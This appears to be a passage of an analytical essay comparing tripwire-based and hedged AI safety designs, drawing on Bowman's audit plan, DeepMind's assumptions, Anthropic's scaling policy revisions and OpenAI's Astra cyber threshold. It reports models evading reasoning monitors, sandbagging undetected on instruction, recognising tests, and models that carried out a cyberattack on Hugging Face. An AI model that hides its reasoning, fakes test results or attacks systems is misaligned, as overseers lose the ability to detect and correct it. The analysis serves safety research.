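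Bowman acknowledges that warning signs are often ambiguous, because a behavioural test cannot clearly separate a mistake from a deliberate pattern. Bowman therefore proposes a loose threshold, where developers should react if well-informed experts come to think that the model is less well aligned than expected, or that there is a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment. These judgements would also depend on what competitors are doing, and developers would investigate more thoroughly when others are not already taking much greater risks. That is realistic, but it weakens one of the main advantages of a tripwire, which is that competition should not be able to move the threshold.

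The plan could also be expensive, because each attempt might mean discarding a large part of a training run. Bowman accepts that aligning a model adequately could be enormously slow. The plan is inexpensive only if the audits rarely find anything serious.

Some findings would cast doubt on the audits themselves. Bowman's examples include a model that reasons carefully about how to get past several behavioural tests, and one that misbehaves in a staged situation while the tools for inspecting its internals show nothing unusual. Retraining the model would not be enough in either case, because the developer could no longer trust the audits to show whether the retraining had worked.

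### What several checks are worth together

According to Bowman, no single audit method is reliable enough, but half a dozen good ones should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early human-level system. This depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose each of six checks misses half of all failures. If the checks are independent, all six miss the same failure about 1.6 per cent of the time, or (½)⁶. If they are fully correlated, they all miss the same failures, so the six together still miss 50 per cent, the same as one check.

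The truth probably lies in between, and even a small shared weakness matters a great deal. Suppose one failure in ten is invisible to every check, and the checks are independent for the rest. If each check misses half of all failures, the six together miss 10.7 per cent, and six more of the same quality would reduce that only to 10.0 per cent. A developer should instead look for a different kind of check. Dung and Mai's ratings of which safety techniques fail together are one attempt to guide that choice.

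The chance that a model that passes is sound also depends on how common flawed models are. Suppose the checks together pass 5 per cent of flawed models and 95 per cent of sound ones.

| Candidate models that are flawed | Flawed models that pass, per 1,000 candidates | Sound models that pass, per 1,000 candidates | Passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

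People who think that ordinary training usually works will trust a model that passes an audit, while people who think that it almost always produces a flawed model will find the same result nearly worthless, even if both groups agree on how accurate the audit is. This explains much of the disagreement about Bowman's plan.

The number of attempts is evidence about which group is right. When half of the candidates are flawed, a developer needs two attempts on average to get a model that passes. When 99 per cent are flawed, the average is 17. Suppose the developer at first thinks these two cases are equally likely, and the first model to pass is the tenth. The odds are then about 35 to 1 that 99 per cent of the candidates are flawed, and the chance that the model that passed is flawed is about 82 per cent.

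These figures assume that retraining does not weaken the checks. It may, because every change that makes a warning sign disappear favours models that don't trigger it, whether or not they are sound. If each round of retraining doubled a flawed model's chance of passing, that chance would rise from 5 to 40 per cent after three rounds. Then 30 per cent of the passing models would be flawed, even if only half of the candidates were.

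Bowman acknowledges this selection pressure and thinks its effect depends on the quality and variety of the checks. A developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening them, but with only two or three methods, a dangerous model might get through after a handful of rounds. Bowman proposes introducing new checks late in the process, when retraining has not had a chance to weaken them.

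### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Tripwires are easier to design when a developer states what its plan relies on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Google DeepMind. The plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It combines training methods meant to produce an aligned model with security measures in case that training fails, and it concentrates on measures that developers could add to current systems at short notice. The plan relies on five assumptions about how AI will develop, which would not all have the same consequences if they were wrong.

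| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach, which relies on large-scale learning and search | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks; if a new approach takes over, much of the plan no longer applies |
| AI abilities will not stop at the level of the most capable people | The systems are less dangerous than the plan allows for |
| The date of highly capable AI is uncertain, and it could arrive by 2030 | If it is certain to come later, DeepMind has prepared early |
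| AI that does research could accelerate progress | Developers have more time to react |
| Abilities will not jump far ahead of what goes into building a system | A dangerous ability could appear before anyone has prepared for it |

The three middle assumptions are cautious. If they are wrong, DeepMind will have prepared for a danger that was smaller or further away than it feared. Only the first and last could leave the plan inadequate if they are wrong, so they most need tripwires.

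Both have observable indicators. According to the paper, either a lasting stall in progress or a new approach replacing the current one would falsify the first assumption. The paper also tracks the inputs behind recent progress, such as the computation used for the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues say that DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its plan if a new approach took over, but this response doesn't provide another plan to fall back on.

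The plan's last assumption, approximate continuity, is that sudden improvements in AI models will not be too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement would be too large if a model went from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. Improvements would be too frequent if developers could not handle them at reasonable expense. The limit on generality matters because a model that suddenly improves at only one thing will probably still lack other abilities it would need to do serious harm.

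A developer could turn these criteria into a tripwire by forecasting each new model's test scores and treating a large error as an alarm. Research reviewed in the paper suggests that this is feasible for broad abilities. In one study, forecasts of overall scores were off by at most 20 percentage points when researchers extrapolated to models trained with ten times the computation. Individual tasks are less predictable, but the paper found only a few cases in which a model went from chance-level accuracy to more than 90 per cent in one step. Forecasts would still miss some surprises, because someone outside the company may find a new way to prompt or equip a released model that suddenly makes it much more capable.

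This assumption does not guarantee that the timing condition holds. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to its inputs (computation, data and research effort), but explicitly do not assume that it is smooth over time. If AI systems take over research, effort could multiply within months, and a model could pass through several levels of ability between two quarterly tests without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues propose having AI systems do more of the safety work so that detection and response speed up too, but developers can rely on this only if they can trust those systems.

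Shah and colleagues also put off addressing some risks until there is more evidence about them, which makes sense only if somebody watches for that evidence. One is that a model's goals change while it is in use, as it learns new concepts from its own reasoning. They would monitor how well models learn new skills on the spot, and mention the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of this. In April 2025 they thought models were still too weak at it for the risk to be pressing. Leading models now do very well on later versions of those puzzles, so by this indicator the risk deserves another look.

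### The case of readable reasoning

Developers have tested few assumptions as closely as the one that a model's written reasoning is informative. Training on the reasoning text can teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts, so a careful developer avoids such training and forgoes any improvement in behaviour or performance it would have brought. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax" in 2025.

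Later that year Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published a set of tests for monitorability. A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score combines how many real cases the monitor recognises with how many innocent ones it leaves alone. The researchers tracked two earlier models through training, and average monitorability did not fall much. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the models wrote less as training went on and monitorability dropped, which a tripwire set on the average would not have detected.

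The tests also showed that monitorability generally improves when models reason at greater length. Letting a model write more than it needs to may therefore be another way to keep it monitorable, though this takes more computation and slows its answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, analyzes the model's drop in monitorability from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower for Astra across most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When both models reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed, although it persisted on some tests. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw both reasoning and actions did worse across most lengths.

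OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. It treats this as an early warning, because a model that can control its reasoning text might also be able to disguise its reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate was 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the rise came between Sol, released in July, and Astra, released about two months later. If a developer had set its threshold at 30 per cent, the rate would have gone from about half the threshold to twice it in one release, with no reading in between to act on.

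Astra can also do much more without writing out any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. This weakens the main reason for relying on written reasoning, which is that models need it for hard tasks. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

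The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training. If so, it had accepted the tax that Baker and colleagues described, and monitorability still fell.

OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. The decline in monitorability could explain part of this improvement, because the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misaligned actions. For the two models to be equally misaligned, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a misaligned action by Astra as one by Sol. That seems like a large drop, especially as Astra's actions are easier to judge than Sol's.

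Astra was also more likely than Sol to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test (9.6 per cent of those tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent). The improvement remained when the tasks in which either model did so were left out. In separate tests, the evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in 41 per cent of Astra's responses at a high reasoning setting. Because of this, and because it had only a few days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A model's growing awareness of its situation can thus weaken several checks at once.

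OpenAI's arrangement has strong indicators for a tripwire but a weak threshold. The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The statement gives no number for the limit, though OpenAI has said it will share more about its approach. So far, the company has responded by investigating the causes and monitoring more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". These monitors cover actions as well as reasoning, so they are a partial fallback for monitors that rely on the text alone.

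The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, released in November, evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

### Silent failure

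OpenAI could at least see its indicators getting worse. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the most dangerous failures will not be visible in this way. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI alignment, he thinks, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. His account of how this process breaks down directly challenges tripwires.

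Problems can become hidden without anyone intending it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them, but the customers are no better off. In Wentworth's view, training a model on human ratings hides problems in the same way, because it rewards the model for faults that people systematically overlook. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that a company notices some problems, trains them away and ends up with problems that are harder to notice.

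Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, and the generator works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, so no test shows that it could. Other harms appear too slowly for tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of reasonable length would have revealed the harm it did to people over decades.

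Bowman's plan offers the best reply to the problem of hidden faults. The executive's mistake was to reward programmers for a quieter dashboard. Bowman would use a warning sign to find and treat the cause of a problem, rather than simply train the symptom away. Shah and colleagues also caution against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. This reduces the pressure that Wentworth describes, although some remains whenever developers keep retraining until the checks stop raising warnings.

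Bowman also proposes a way to measure silent failure. Researchers who know every check would try to build a misaligned model that passes them all and then takes a harmful action in a simulation. If they succeed, they have found a silent failure before it could do any damage, and the developer can improve the checks. If they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because there are many more ways to be misaligned than any team can try. The method does not help with the fusion generator either, because researchers can't test for a failure they haven't thought of.

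Another option is to set the tripwire on what a model could hide, without waiting for evidence that it is hiding anything. OpenAI's controllability test does this. A developer could switch to a fallback once a model becomes capable of failing undetected, even if its behaviour has been perfect. Bowman similarly suggests that ordinary capability tests will help show when models have outgrown his plan. But a model might also conceal its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it did so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or completely evade their monitors, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

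A tripwire on ability therefore has to trigger early, while models are still too weak to fake their test results. The earlier it triggers, the longer the developer must use the fallback, and the closer the loss in capability comes to the loss under a hedged design.

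## What developers did when their tripwires fired

Since 2023, AI companies have used capability tripwires to check the assumption that a model is too weak to do grave harm, whoever uses it and whatever its goals. They have promised to add stronger safeguards or stop if tests suggest that this assumption may be failing.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire capability".

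In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give an amateur a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in a form that would not give such advice even to a determined user, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

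People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to need little more than the tests.

Testing is the difficult part because nobody can run the ideal experiment. Researchers would have to give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers instead mostly use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

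Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that developers act when the capability seems near. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer in scale. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its techniques, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) expected that developers would probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, since better prompting or tools might bring it out later. He also warned against expecting voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulation in the long run, and suggested that early promises could include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to build a more capable model. He proposed six capabilities that might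 deserve such commitments.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In the version in force in May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent misuse and skilled thieves not working for a state.

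A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that these safeguards also applied to any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next most advanced model these safeguards whether or not it proved to need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. The company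 released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic had prepared its response before it was due. It ran classifiers of the kind it had developed earlier that year, which at first covered only biological weapons, and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, the limit would make copying them slow, giving the company a chance to notice a theft.

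Anthropic described the extra computation as moderate. It expected false alarms in a narrow range of traffic, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. It later called the overall cost to the company reasonable, but gave no figure for the security work.

The company had also loosened its own requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*) welcomed the safeguards but argued that a company should not quietly weaken its requirements at the last minute so that it can meet them.

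In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affect the risk from weapons. That risk, it says, comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak is more likely to allow than theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only days before the standard took effect, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the older version of the standard.

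Further testing did not settle whether the safeguards were necessary. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 safeguards and now promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do.

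### The commitment to pause

The safeguards for later levels looked much harder to achieve. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. No measurement triggered this change, and Anthropic made it before its models reached the levels at which the commitment might have forced it to stop.

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments and other developers to act, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation, and some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, RAND's highest security standard for model weights aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND considers this impossible at present and expects it to require help from national security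 agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also made a broader argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The race models only partly support the argument, because in some of them one developer's restraint lowers the danger even though a less careful rival gains ground.

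The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.
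- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation where safeguards would hurt the company most.

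In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was conditional too. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Until 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

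Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that describes the risk as too high while justifying the release will not have the same effect. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open change of policy to keeping the promise and then using the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small.

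Williams and Freund's view became more positive as they studied the replacement measures. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, including on internal models that pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting.

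Critics also felt misled. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told them, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold the company to it. The rewrite spared Anthropic the risk of a costly pause but made some people less willing to believe its promises.

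Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, it added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of the three promises applies. That sentence remains in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, but it has no threshold, so it is not a tripwire. Another revision in April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

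The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. The lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. But it admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, along with the promise to make a full case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models at that level.

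Anthropic redefined the remaining threshold in April and again in July. It is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If models would normally become nine times better in a year, counting both computation and efficiency, doubling the speed would make them 81 times better, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would happen in one. The threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

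Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, and some of these changes do make it clearer. But the lower threshold would have given an earlier warning. If the company waits to observe a doubling before it responds, it will be short of time to act when it most needs it.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical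 standard. It had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced its measures for Astra.

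Two separate events slowed OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. In July, models the company was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not involved in the attack, but a few weeks later, tests suggested that it might have reached the Critical threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Response to the Hugging Face attack | Response to Astra's test results |
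|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI stops research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, and pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | |
| 7 August | | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on it that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run is still on hold | Many Astra tasks are still paused |
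| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | |
| 1 September | | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases Astra, with access to its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI announced the first warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching its conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

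OpenAI continued only the work on Astra that met its new rules, which required isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. Whether this kept the original promise depends on how one reads it. The promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it can be very short, and the company listed its new controls in the same announcement that disclosed the warning. However, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published 11 days later, still described updating the framework as a future task, even though the update was supposed to prepare for the model before it arrived.

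The uncertainty lasted 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

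OpenAI could settle the question because testers can safely attack their own copy of a browser, which lets them measure something very close to the dangerous ability. They have no test for biological weapons that is both as safe and as direct, which helps explain why Anthropic's results stayed ambiguous for so long.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Outsiders cannot say how much this delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, but some of its training had already stopped for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI cited both events when it described "great cost and delays" to its research.

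The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitored. After the attack, it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. The warning about Astra extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools.

OpenAI warned that the new checks would also sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops. OpenAI did not say how often its checks interrupted harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent agencies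 and businesses from doing some work to fix their own vulnerabilities. Only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced abilities at first.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the thresholds. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, so the models that carried out the attack had not triggered that tripwire, and OpenAI learned of the danger only after the attack had done harm. OpenAI later found that the safeguards in its released products would probably have prevented the attack, but its monitoring had not covered all training and research that used tools. It responded more broadly than it did to Astra's test results, pausing reinforcement learning on all its latest models intended for release, although the framework did not specifically promise this.

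### When an uncertain result turns a tripwire into a hedge

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they knew whether a model had crossed the threshold. If developers must add safeguards whenever they cannot prove a model is safe, and tests rarely prove it, they end up using the safeguards all the time. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures have become a hedge in this way. The company introduced them provisionally for Opus 4, never established that the model needed them, and now intends to keep them.

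Even so, the tripwire allowed Anthropic to operate without ASL-3 safeguards for about 20 months after publishing its first policy, whereas a hedged design would have required them throughout. Anthropic could also still distinguish between models with its tests, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation as Opus 4, did not approach the threshold. The precautions OpenAI took on 7 August turned out to be necessary, so its early response wasted little.

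OpenAI applies the same presumption on a much smaller scale in its internal monitoring. When the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is easier to sustain than a permanent safeguard, because a mistaken pause interrupts only one activity, which staff can restart after investigating.

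But uncertainty does not always make developers more cautious. Suppose a dangerous ability would cause a loss of 100 if the developer did nothing, and safeguards would prevent all of it. If the safeguards cost 1, the developer should use them once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 1 per cent. If they cost 50, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A test result that suggests a 10 per cent chance therefore justifies safeguards that cost 1, but not safeguards that cost 50.

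A burdensome response also gives the developer a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Williams and Freund describe this problem in Anthropic's old policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 fits the pattern, though it does not prove bad faith. The company relied on subjective evidence to conclude that the model was below the threshold, and took the easy precaution of writing a report.

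### When a costly response falls due

Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause is the clearest evidence that developers may rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. The late change to its security standard and the removal of the lower threshold for automated research are further evidence. OpenAI formally kept its promise but interpreted "halt" narrowly enough for much of its work to continue.

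Evidence also suggests that such promises affect what companies do. Anthropic says its policy made it develop better classifiers, and it had them ready when Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development even though rivals were close behind. A company can also slow down without a binding promise, as OpenAI did when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

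The companies carried out the responses whose burden was tolerable, involving some extra computation, weeks of delay and some frustrated users. Anthropic withdrew the one with no upper limit, a pause that could have lasted until someone solved a security problem that RAND considers unsolvable for now. Two companies and a handful of decisions are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that a developer is more likely to keep a promise if it has prepared the fallback in advance and knows roughly how large the burden will be.

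Outside enforcement could make developers more likely to keep burdensome promises, as Karnofsky argued in 2024. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets such requirements through separate documents, so it remains free to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

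## Comparing safety gained per unit of capability cost

A hedged design protects well against a failed assumption, but perhaps few developers will adopt it. An assumption-specific design is easier to adopt, but its tripwire may miss the failure, or the developer may not respond as promised. A simple model lets us compare the two. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real design, and are meant to show which inputs matter most.

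### The model

Take one foundational assumption, and let "the risk" be the harm to expect from its failure. A hedged design removes a share 1 − r of the risk, where r is the share that remains, and has a constant capability cost k. A tripwire removes

d × u,

where d is the chance that it detects the failure early enough and u is the chance that the developer then carries out the promised response. The capability cost is

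m + g × u × R,

where m is the small running cost of the measurements, g is the chance of any alarm, true or false, and R is the cost of responding. One point of cost is 1 per cent of the system's value to its developer. Multiplying the risk removed by the adoption share gives the total effect across all developers.

Suppose the hedged design leaves a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1) and lowers capability by 10 points, and 30 per cent of developers adopt it. Suppose the tripwire detects half of failures in time (d = 0.5), developers respond 60 per cent of the time (u = 0.6), and 90 per cent of developers adopt it. Measuring lowers capability by 1 point, the chance of an alarm is 20 per cent, and responding lowers capability by 20 points.

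| | Hedged design | Design with a tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed where developers use it | 90% | 30% |
| Capability cost | 10 points | 3.4 points |
| Share of risk removed per point | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| Adoption share | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total risk removed | 27% | 27% |

With these inputs the two designs are practically tied, both in total and per point, but the tie is easy to break. Each row below changes only one input.

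| Change | Design affected | Share of risk removed per point | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law raises adoption from 0.3 to 0.9 | Hedged | 0.090 | 81% |
| Engineers halve the cost, from 10 points to 5 | Hedged | 0.180 | 27% |
| Most failures are silent (d falls from 0.5 to 0.1) | Tripwire | 0.018 | 5.4% |
| Developers always respond (u rises from 0.6 to 1) | Tripwire | 0.100 | 45% |
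| Alarms become twice as common (g = 0.4) | Tripwire | 0.052 | 27% |
| The response costs half as much (R = 10) | Tripwire | 0.136 | 27% |

Efficiency, the risk removed per point of capability lost, differs from total safety. The law triples the total risk the hedged design removes but doesn't change its efficiency. Extra false alarms make the tripwire much less efficient but don't reduce safety. A precaution that lowers capability by 0.1 points and removes 2 per cent of the risk is more than twice as efficient as either design, but even if everyone adopted it, 98 per cent of the risk would remain. A developer can use efficiency to decide which precautions to adopt first, but needs the total risk removed to judge whether they are enough.

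The more time a developer has, the further it can go beyond the most efficient measures. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different degrees of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of safety work, and action by the United States government might allow one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of two to nine months. In a still worse case, a small team inside a company has little computing power and should look for efficiency. Governments with ten years could adopt a hedge even if a tripwire gave more safety for the capability given up.

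The likelihood that the assumption fails also matters. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and that the tripwire raises a false alarm in 12.5 per cent of the cases where it holds. True and false alarms then each have a probability of 10 per cent, which gives the 20 per cent used above. If the chance of failure were only 2 per cent, there would be fewer alarms, the tripwire design would cost 2.6 points, and it would remove 0.116 of the risk per point, against 0.090 for the hedge. If the chance were 50 per cent, the figure would drop to 0.063. Tripwires therefore suit assumptions that will probably hold, and hedges suit those that probably won't. (With a 2 per cent chance of failure there is also ten times less risk to remove, so either design is a worse buy.)

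### Inputs that move together

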